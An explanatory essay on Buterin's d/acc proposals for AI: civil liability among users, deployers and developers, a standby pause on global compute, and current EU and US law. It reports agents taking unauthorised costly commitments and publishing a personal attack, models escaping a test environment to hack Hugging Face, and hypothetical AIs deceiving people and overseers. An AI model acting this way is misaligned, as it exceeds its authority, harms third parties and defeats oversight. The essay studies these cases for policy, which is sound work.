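# Liability rules and a standby pause on global AI compute: the d/acc proposals for fast AI progress

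## What is d/acc, and why did it come to propose slowing AI?

d/acc is a philosophy of technology that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, set out in November 2023. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that celebrates technological progress and wants more of it sooner. Buterin kept the acceleration and added a direction. People should speed up the technologies that help them protect themselves, and should favour those that spread power around over those that gather it in a few hands. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential", the last meaning that some technologies ought to advance faster than others.

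For its first year, d/acc was mostly a list of things to build. In January 2025, Buterin added two policy proposals for a world where superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) might be about five years away. The first would make people pay for the harm AI causes. The second, held in reserve, would let the world cut its available AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. This conflicts somewhat with a philosophy based on distrust of central control, and Buterin proposed it in response to a particular criticism.

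### Why easy defence goes with decentralized politics

The founding essay of d/acc, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), was partly a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had just published a manifesto for technology and markets. Buterin agreed with much of it. He pointed to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which two world wars are dips in a steeply rising line, and called the harm from even a decade's delay "incredibly high". But he disagreed with Andreessen that the profit motive alone would lead people to develop the right technologies. He noted that the ozone layer is recovering because countries signed the Montreal Protocol and acted on it.

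To decide which technologies to favour, Buterin sorted them by how they affect the balance between attack and defence, where "attack" covers anything done against other people's interests that they feel a need to react to. When defence is easy, fewer people die and less is destroyed. Easy defence also has a political benefit, because it helps decentralised and self-governing societies survive. Switzerland, which gives large powers to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, has survived heavy outside pressure partly through good political strategy and partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The stateless societies of Zomia, a highland region of Asia, kept their independence in similar terrain. In Buterin's telling, the open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite politics.

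In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains these examples by arguing that where defence is hard, the likely result is a period of war of all against all, followed by rule of the strongest. People who cannot protect themselves need a protector, who then tends to stay in power.

A few mountain societies are weak evidence for a general law, and applying that law to technology relies on an analogy with terrain. But the 2023 essay also argues, without relying on history, that defensive technology can replace coercion. If computers are hard to break into, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers. Nobody has to go after people for spreading a disease if vaccines arrive quickly. Buterin admitted that the division between offensive and defensive technologies is imprecise (nuclear weapons favour attack, while nuclear power favours neither side), but he thought the principle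 still held, much as the principle of "freedom" does despite arguments about taxation.

The list of things to build covers air filters and open-source vaccines, infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, secure operating systems, and tools that help people tell true claims from false ones. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had already called this way of choosing among technologies "differential technology development". Buterin added the emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

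### The centre as a source of risk

A more familiar answer to dangerous technology is to put it under the control of a responsible body. Buterin saw "far too many plans to save the world" that gave a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that things would turn out well. His example was the board of OpenAI, which had tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, only days before and would not explain why. He described the board as five unaccountable people acting on secret information.

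He also ran nine polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolized by a single group with a decade's head start or delayed by a decade for everyone. The polls varied in platform and in the group named as the monopolist. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and reached only people who happened to see his posts, so they are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They did lead him to wonder in passing whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing schemes that leave it to a few firms, but he did not develop the idea.

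AI heightens the worry about centralised power. Rulers of large empires used to lack the attention to control distant provinces closely, which left those provinces some freedom. In 2023 OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin feared that the same managerial technology would let a political elite of 500 tightly control a whole country, leaving its opponents no distant province where they could regroup.

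The 2025 essay argued that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and Buterin gave three examples from Covid. Research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air. Compulsory distancing and vaccination produced a political backlash that could last for decades. The first example is conjecture, as Buterin acknowledges, and the strength of the third depends on what one thinks the mandates achieved. The WHO example is the clearest, because a single authority was wrong and a great many people followed it.

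In the same essay, Buterin rejected slowing technology down as a general strategy. He argued that delay gives up large benefits and is unstable, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He acknowledged that restraint had worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but thought it could not work forever.

### The criticism from short timelines

The 2023 essay appealed to people on opposing sides of the AI debate. Rob Wiblin noted in a 2024 interview with Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that both Andreessen and a prominent account devoted to the dangers of AI had shared it approvingly. Buterin explained that he took seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that a body created to prevent this will become a world dictatorship. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9%, slightly down from the year before, and thought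 the most alarming timelines had become less likely.

People who work on AI safety were less easily satisfied. Their objection, which Buterin called the most compelling he had received, was roughly that the world could build all these good things if it had fifty years, but artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, may be three years away, and superintelligence another three after that. On that schedule, speeding up the good technology is not enough. Someone also has to slow down the bad, which means strong regulation that will annoy powerful people.

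The objection is serious because nearly everything on the d/acc list takes time. Even Buterin's own answer to superintelligence was a slow one, starting with AI that works as a tool for people, then moving to brain-computer interfaces and eventually some merging of human and machine minds. He had also observed that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, as with smog and acid rain. That pattern is much less reassuring for superintelligence, which by his own account might leave no survivors to build the next generation.

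Buterin conceded that his first d/acc essay had offered nothing on slowing AI beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty, but asked what regulation he would support in the least convenient world, where the risk is high and the time is short. Many people now think they live in that world. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes a camp that thinks superintelligence is less than three years away.

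### Two cautions about regulation

Before proposing anything, he gave two reasons to be wary of new rules. The first is that they can overfit. In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the data at hand so closely that it fails on new data. A law can likewise fit the circumstances of the year it was written so closely that it fails when they change.

His example was SB 1047, the main American AI bill of 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to take safety measures and made them liable if they took too little care. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million. In training, a developer builds up a model's abilities by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data. The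 bill also covered new versions of these models if the further training, called fine-tuning, cost more than $10 million.

Buterin disagreed with the many critics who called the bill a threat to open-source AI, because its thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them. But he complained that the thresholds were already becoming outdated. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a top-quality model for about $6 million. And in newer models such as OpenAI's o1, spending was moving from training to inference (running the finished model), which a threshold on training cost does not measure.

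The drafters had foreseen part of this. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, would have had a state agency reset the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the $100 million floor was fixed in the statute and adjusted only for inflation, so a model that cost $6 million to train from scratch would have fallen outside the bill whatever computing threshold the agency set. The example therefore holds up rather well, even with the annual updates.

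California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in September 2024 on partly similar grounds. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that rules need to keep pace with the technology. He also wanted the rules to depend on where and for what purpose people use a system, whereas SB 1047 treated a large model's most trivial functions as strictly as its riskiest.

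Buterin's second caution was that if a superintelligence caused a catastrophe, the people responsible would most likely be working for a military. Militaries are willing to do frightening things, they make mistakes, and they were already using AI in Ukraine and Gaza. Yet a government that passes a safety law will by default exempt its own forces and the companies that work closely with them.

SB 1047 also fits this pattern, though less neatly. In the text AGORA preserves, the duties fall on a "person", and the definition lists only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies. The bill's main safety duties also don't apply where they would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with the federal government, but they still cover every other use of the same model. Buterin expected this kind of exemption, although a single state could hardly have regulated the Pentagon anyway.

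### Liability first, hardware second

With the two cautions in mind, Buterin looked for rules that would avoid both problems as far as possible. The first was civil liability, under which someone who wrongfully harms another person can be made to pay compensation. Liability lets people choose their own precautions, which a safety regulation would prescribe in advance, and relies on the prospect of a lawsuit to make them choose well. Buterin valued it because it applies whatever kind of model caused the harm and whatever that model cost. He would place liability as close to the user as possible, and extend it to better-funded parties where users could not pay. He acknowledged that it does little about the second caution, because militaries and others "above the law" have little to fear from a lawsuit.

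Buterin's second proposal is a hardware pause, which he would support only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability rules. The aim is a standing ability to cut the world's available compute to between a tenth and a hundredth of its normal level at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Whether to build this ability depends on whether liability rules look too weak, and Buterin gave no test for that. Using it would be a separate decision, based on warning signs that an AI close to superintelligence was starting to do things that risked catastrophe.

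Compute is processing power, the capacity to carry out the calculations used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres and link with very fast connections. The text of SB 1047 in AGORA defines a "computing cluster" as a group of networked machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The smallest such cluster, running at full speed, would pass the bill's training threshold in just under twelve days. The pause would apply to industrial hardware of this sort, not to laptops or phones.

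In Buterin's preferred version of the pause, each chip keeps running only while it receives fresh permission every week from several international bodies. Each permission carries a digital signature, which is a number computed from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message, but cannot use that key to forge a new signature. The chip can do this check itself. The scheme could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Buterin's example is a passport holder who proves that they are a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen.

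Buterin wrote that both strategies "have holes in them" and are temporary stopgaps, because whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do about five years later. They would give the original d/acc programme more time. An AI trying to take over might hack the world's computers, release an engineered plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another, and d/acc has a branch of defensive technology for each threat. He expected liability to help directly by giving people all over the world a reason to adopt those defences before they needed them, but he did not want it applied everywhere, because small innovators also benefit from not having to fear lawsuits.

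## Who should pay when AI causes harm: the user, the deployer or the developer?

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent breaks into a customer's bank account. The customer could seek compensation from three parties: the user, which is the firm; the deployer, which sold the firm access to the agent; and the developer, which trained the model behind it. One company is often both deployer and developer. Buterin would start with the user when assigning liability.

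### The case for starting with the user

The argument for holding users liable is that they decide exactly how to use a model, and they will decide more carefully if they have to pay for the consequences. A developer finishes training a model before anyone knows what people will do with it, and Buterin notes that the link between how a model is built and how people end up using it is often unclear.

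User liability would also change what people buy. If users must pay for the harm their AI causes, they will want one that keeps checking what they intend. Buterin calls such tools "mecha suits for the human mind", after the piloted robots of science fiction, and contrasts them with new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life, which might go rogue. A mecha suit would cause a catastrophe only if its user wanted one. This demand would push developers away from the riskiest designs without a regulator having to define them.

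Finally, a developer that owes damages for anything its customers do has good reason to check their identities, watch what they type, keep its models closed and refuse to serve whole regions. Buterin also fears that governments and companies would quietly agree to restrict certain users, as has happened when banks close the accounts of people they find troublesome. All of this concentrates power, which is a serious drawback by d/acc's own standards.

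The argument for holding users liable is stronger for accidents than for malice. Damages will not deter a user who wants to release a plague, and an AI that follows its user's intentions won't protect others from that user. Buterin also accepts the standard objection that users may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. Someone with money needs a reason to take care, and deployers and developers are easy to find and strongly influence how safe a model is.

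### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay for it?

Economists who study accidents usually begin with prevention. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turns this into a test for courts. The court decides which party was best placed to judge which precautions were worth taking and to act on that judgment, then makes that party pay. The court does not have to judge the precautions itself.

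With AI, who can most easily prevent harm depends on the precaution. The user is best placed to decide whether to give an agent the company's bank password. The developer can make a model refuse to help design a pathogen, and doing this once covers millions of users. The deployer chooses which tools the agent can reach and can cut off a customer who abuses them. So the claim that the user decides how the AI is used covers only some of the decisions that matter. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that those who host and deploy the models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

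*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes dividing fault along similar lines. A developer could sometimes be relieved of responsibility if a user deliberately defeated its sound safeguards. If the AI had identified the danger in its own logs or risk assessments, the law would treat the developer as having known about it.

Holding the cheapest cost avoider liable is not enough if that party cannot pay for the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the possible penalty as $30,000, because a court cannot collect more. Such people take too little care, and they take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay the full cost.

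The effect is enormous when the possible harm is large. Take a harm of $1 billion with a 2% chance of happening, and a precaution that costs $2 million and halves the chance. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm (1% of $1 billion), so it is well worth taking. But the incentive depends on who is liable:

| | User with $1 million in assets | Developer able to pay in full |
|---|---|---|
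| Expected damages without the precaution | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Expected damages with it | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Saving | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 million | $2 million |

The user does nothing, even if someone offers to lend the money. The developer takes the precaution.

Liability makes the precaution worthwhile only for parties with enough assets, and the threshold depends on the rule. Under strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, the precaution saves 1% of the party's assets, so it pays for itself only if those assets exceed $200 million. Under negligence, a party that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves the full 2% and pays for itself above $100 million. Shavell proves more generally that negligence induces proper care from some people who are too poor for strict liability to do so. But negligence requires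 courts to know what proper care is, which is hard with a new technology.

Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, and extending liability to someone connected with the person who caused the harm. Extending liability works to the extent that the connected party has assets at stake and can control what that person does. Developers often have money and some control, which supports extending liability to them.

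### Would customers insist on safer AI?

Buterin thinks people overstate the problem of users who are too poor to pay damages. Some customers are too small to sue, but the average customer of an AI developer is not, so developers would still want to offer products that come with some assurance against large legal bills.

The economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier had already examined this idea for guns, cars and lawnmowers. Their 2005 paper, *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, models a competitive market in which both manufacturers and buyers can reduce the danger to bystanders. In the model, when buyers can pay for any harm they cause, holding only them liable gives the best outcome. They use the product carefully and will pay extra for safety features, so manufacturers supply those features. Buterin's proposal relies on the same mechanism.

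It fails for buyers who cannot pay damages. They want a cheap product and don't much care whether it endangers others, so sellers supply one. If some buyers can pay and others can't, the market splits, with safe products for those who can and dangerous ones for those who can't. The average customer's solvency then does little for someone harmed by a customer who can't pay.

Liability may work somewhat better for AI than for lawnmowers, because a developer can sell the same model to everybody, so safeguards demanded by rich customers also protect people from harm caused by poor ones. In the $1 billion example, customers who could pay the full damages would fund the $2 million precaution if they accounted for about a fifth of the risk. Adding poorer customers hardly helps. If the same 2% risk were spread among a million users with $1 million each, and any one of them might cause the whole harm,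 the precaution would save them only $10,000 in total.

But very few customers can pay $1 billion. A company that can cover a $100,000 mistake by its AI is judgment-proof if the same AI helps cause an epidemic. The reply about average customers is therefore good for everyday harms but weak for the catastrophes that led Buterin to propose regulation. Hay and Spier also assume that buyers observe exactly how safe a product is, and note that the result may fail when buyers misjudge the risk. Buyers of AI can't easily judge that risk, because AI systems regularly surprise even the people who made them.

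Hay and Spier find that when buyers are identical and cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, the best form of strict liability makes the buyer pay first, up to the limit of their assets, and the manufacturer pay the rest. This is very close to placing liability as near the user as possible and extending it when the user runs out of money. In the example, the user would owe $1 million and the developer $999 million. Taking the precaution would save the developer $9.99 million, so the developer would take it.

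The rule has a drawback when buyers differ. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of buyers do no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer must pay for the harm, it has to add $3 to the price of every sale, and at $13 all the harmless buyers stop buying. The price then rises to $310, and only the harmful buyers remain. Holding buyers alone liable would have been better, even though the harmful ones could pay nothing for the harm they cause.

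Manufacturers could avoid this distortion if they could tell harmless buyers from harmful ones and charge them different prices. For an AI company, that means finding out who its customers are and what they do, which is the surveillance Buterin wanted to prevent. Even a developer that pays only the shortfall for harms its customers cause has a reason to collect this information.

In a second version of the model, buyers differ in wealth, and the best rule depends on how many cannot pay for the harm they cause. Holding buyers alone liable is better until that number passes some cutoff, after which manufacturers should cover the shortfall. Nobody has calculated that cutoff for AI. But almost no user could pay for a catastrophic harm, so there is a strong case for making developers cover the shortfall in such cases.

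Juries often divide the fault, and they may not divide it as an economist would. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the deployer. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the measure.

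Shifting blame to a user who is too poor to pay reduces what the victim collects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect everything owed from any defendant who was partly at fault. For a $100,000 loss, if the user bears 98% of the fault and the deployer and victim 1% each, the deployer could have to pay $99,000. This is harsh on a deployer who made a small mistake, but unlike Hay and Spier's rule, it does not make a careful deployer pay. The study is small, its participants all had degrees, and they did not deliberate as real jurors do, so its exact percentages deserve little weight.

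Nguyen and colleagues think deployers and developers should mostly settle the split between them by contract, since both are likely to be companies that can bargain over the risk. That seems right when both are large. But a start-up selling an agent built on someone else's model may be no more able to pay damages than its users, and a developer could use its terms of service to shift liability back to deployers and users. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would ban liability waivers and make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable.

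### Agents that nobody told to do it

User liability makes most sense when the user chose the action that caused the harm. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that when an agent causes harm, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. In one case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In another case, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom and reportedly did not review the post.

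Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. Yao calls it "autonomous drift" when an agent changes its own intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking back, and compares it to an employee abandoning the employer's business for a "frolic" of their own. Employers generally do not have to pay for harm an employee causes on a frolic. When an AI agent drifts, responsibility would tend to move to the developer, through strict liability for defective products.

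A defender of user liability could answer that users should pay for drift too, because then they will stop buying agents that drift. The Davos case gives this some support, since a user who has lost 4,000 euros will probably read the next agent's settings more closely. But the harm in that case was to the user himself. The incentive is weaker when the victim is a stranger and the loss is more than the user can afford. It also depends on users being able to tell which agents are likely to drift.

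A serious case in July 2026 involved no customer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that two of its most capable models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The order of liability hardly matters here, because OpenAI both built and ran the models. The harder problem was finding out who was responsible. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realize for nearly a week that it had caused the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If nobody can trace an agent to its maker, there is no one to sue, however rich the maker is. For such cases, Buterin suggests also holding liable the owners of the equipment that an AI hacks and uses.

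### Open-weight models and the "tax" on control

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so there may be no deployer between the user and the developer. Buterin applies a general principle to such models, which is that the law may put a "tax" on control. Under this principle, people may build things they don't control, but if they keep control of what they build, they must use some of that control (his figure is 20%) for public purposes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut people off, so the law can reasonably require it to, but a developer can no longer do either once it has published its model.

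The tax therefore falls mainly on closed models, which suits a philosophy that favors spreading power. Buterin thought the resulting gap for open models was manageable, because the most powerful models would probably be closed. If they turned out to be open, deployer liability would achieve little but also do little damage. He made the same argument for developer liability, adding that someone who wants an open model to do something its developer disallowed must at least fine-tune it first.

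This understates the problem with powerful open models. The developer had complete control until release and gave it up voluntarily. If courts measure control when the harm occurs, a company with a dangerous model can reduce its liability by publishing it, even though nobody can recall the model afterwards. If they measure control at release, the company has to consider what strangers will do with the model for years to come, and may decide never to publish anything powerful. The principle needs a rule about when to measure control, and either choice gives up something that d/acc values.

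Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for developers, would hold them responsible for at least some of the harm that follows a release. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines terrorists building a bioweapon with a modified version of Meta's Llama 4, and thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. But if Chinese companies learned from Llama 4 and started to catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a system that hurt someone, no court would make Meta pay. Weil concludes that some direct regulation of open models may be justified.

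The gap is smaller for commercial uses. A business that sells an agent built on an open model is a deployer with customers and perhaps some money, and it decides what the agent can access. Axios points out that a cloud company may also host the model, which makes responsibility harder to divide but adds another party that can pay. Assigning liability is difficult when an individual runs a dangerous model at home, because the only options are a user who cannot pay and a developer who no longer controls the model.

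### When the harm is too large for anyone to pay

Making a rich developer liable still leaves the judgment-proof problem for harms that exceed its wealth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $2 billion in expected harm. Nobody could collect damages at all after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system or killed everyone.

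Weil proposes charging for such risks before they come true. When an AI causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, for the risk of catastrophe. In his example, an AI running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average. It therefore awards an extra $2 billion, or $20 million per participant.

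Even $2 billion may be too little, because it covers the risk in full only if a deployment like this is certain to produce a smaller failure that ends in court. If only one in four such deployments does, a developer expects to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $8 billion. A court would then need to estimate both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that a smaller failure reaches court before one happens. Weil admits that estimating the first is a formidable problem, but replies that regulators must estimate it too, at least implicitly, and before seeing how the system fails.

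The proposal also rests on strict liability, which already applies to dynamite and pet tigers. Negligence law requires only established precautions, so it gives developers little reason to look for better ones, and for advanced AI nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough. Critics worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, and that governments can directly subsidize research with wider benefits. Shavell's result is harder to answer. It shows that negligence gives stronger incentives than strict liability to a defendant who cannot pay in full, which for a trillion-dollar harm includes practically every developer. Weil proposes punitive damages to fill this gap, but existing doctrine generally requires malice or recklessness. Weil's longer paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating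 Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues that punitive damages would have to be available without either.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar idea in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but wanted a policy that costs little if the danger is small and helps a lot if it is large. He reasoned that for each such disaster there should be many near misses, where the AI tries to hide its plans and fails, for instance. The damages would be

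D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. With M and H both at $10 million and F at 2, a harm involving none of these would cost $20 million. One involving all eight would cost $5.12 billion.

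Courts might find this easier than estimating the odds of a catastrophe, though they would still have to decide whether an AI's values had "changed greatly". The scheme's effect would then depend on M and F, which Hanson leaves open. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in the foom scenario, said that if the scheme applied worldwide, "I could see it actually helping." A reply on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, says the plan at first looked like a nearly total ban on advanced AI, but on reflection seemed better than any likely pause. It suggests making the most ambitious companies insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

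Weil and Hanson both want compulsory insurance, which would put insurers' own money at risk. Weil would make the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer who could not persuade an insurer or raise enough capital could not deploy. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they can't. An insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but even developers cannot yet reliably tell whether their own AI systems are trustworthy.

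Near-miss damages do nothing if there are no near misses, and Weil accepts that they fail if developers can be confident that a revealing failure will never reach court. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might learn to eliminate small warning failures without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes making the penalty depend heavily on how closely the small failure is connected to the catastrophic risk, so that companies gain most by fixing faults that could also cause a disaster. That would help, but the strength of that connection is another thing courts would find hard to estimate.

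These proposals rely on warnings like the Hugging Face breach, in which an AI escaped its test environment and attacked another company. Porcaro describes the data compromise reported so far as fairly benign, so ordinary damages would be small. Hanson's formula would give at least $80 million, with M at $10 million, F at 2 and three conditions met. But someone would have to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

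## How does current law divide liability for AI harm?

Buterin would hold users liable first, then developers. A new European Union law on defective products starts with the developer, and someone who merely uses an AI is not liable under it. The United States has no comparable national law, so victims sue under each state's ordinary rules on negligence and dangerous products. Congress is debating bills that would mostly put more of the cost on developers.

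### Europe starts with the maker

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or the seller's servers. It treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

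Liability under the European rules is strict, but the victim must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. Unlike strict liability in Shavell's model, it covers only harm caused by defects, so a court still has to decide how safe an AI should be.

The directive does make proof easier. Once a victim has a plausible case, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

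The preamble also covers agents that drift from their instructions, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. However, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody, with the best knowledge available at the time, could have discovered the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI because, although models are known to sometimes deceive people or ignore instructions, nobody can reliably find such a fault in a particular model before release. A court will reject the defence if it asks whether people knew of the general problem, but may accept it if it asks whether anyone could have found the particular fault. Member states can abolish the defence for particular kinds of product.

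A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable as a manufacturer, even if another company built the model. If the model was the defective part, its developer is liable too, and the victim can collect the whole sum from either. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer, and some fine-tuning probably counts as substantial modification. Neither contracts nor national laws can limit how much the victim collects.

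Under the directive, a developer whose product is defective owes the victim full compensation even if a user or other third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw. Compensation can be reduced only if the victim, or someone the victim is responsible for, was also at fault. Careless or malicious users remain liable under national law, but the victim usually has to prove they were at fault.

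The directive is much narrower in the kinds of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. Someone who loses only money cannot claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company selling such an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries, but not for these financial losses. The man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos could not use the directive either, nor could Hugging Face, because it is a company. A developer also avoids liability if it proves that it had not put the product on the market or into service, which would help one whose unreleased model broke out during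 testing.

### Open-source software and the question of control

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company later builds such software into its own product, the company is liable for defects in it and the original developer is not. This outcome is close to Buterin's "tax" on control, but the exemption depends on whether the activity is commercial. Giving software away can still be commercial, so a company that publishes a powerful model to attract customers for its other services might still be liable. The exemption is also meant for software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute, so a model whose licence restricts its use may not qualify.

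For defects that arise after a product goes on the market, liability does depend on control, very nearly as Buterin proposed. The manufacturer normally isn't liable for such defects unless they come from software still within its control. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers therefore stays responsible for defects its updates introduce. A company that has released its model for download can more easily argue that someone else introduced the defect.

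The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update can make an old model count as a new product. Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Five days before that deadline, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament. Until Austria passes one, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

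### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Contracts and each country's law on fault mostly govern lost money and harm to businesses. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made claims based on fault easier to win. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

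This proposal would have extended liability further to users of AI than product liability does. In 2020, Parliament had called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission did not go that far, but its revised text of July 2024 increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI, as Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* notes.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. The US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticized European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal was already in trouble. It had little support, and in May Parliament's consumer protection committee called the law premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally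 withdrew it in October 2025.

The agent attacks of 2026 reopened the argument. In a debate that October, the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability law that covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Such a law would close the gap for unreleased models. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, has taken the same view (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers, but those fines do not compensate victims.

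### American courts work with older rules

American victims of AI harm rely mainly on state law. California's general rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in an analysis, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. It applies to users, deployers and developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators these old principles are flexible enough for AI, though he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

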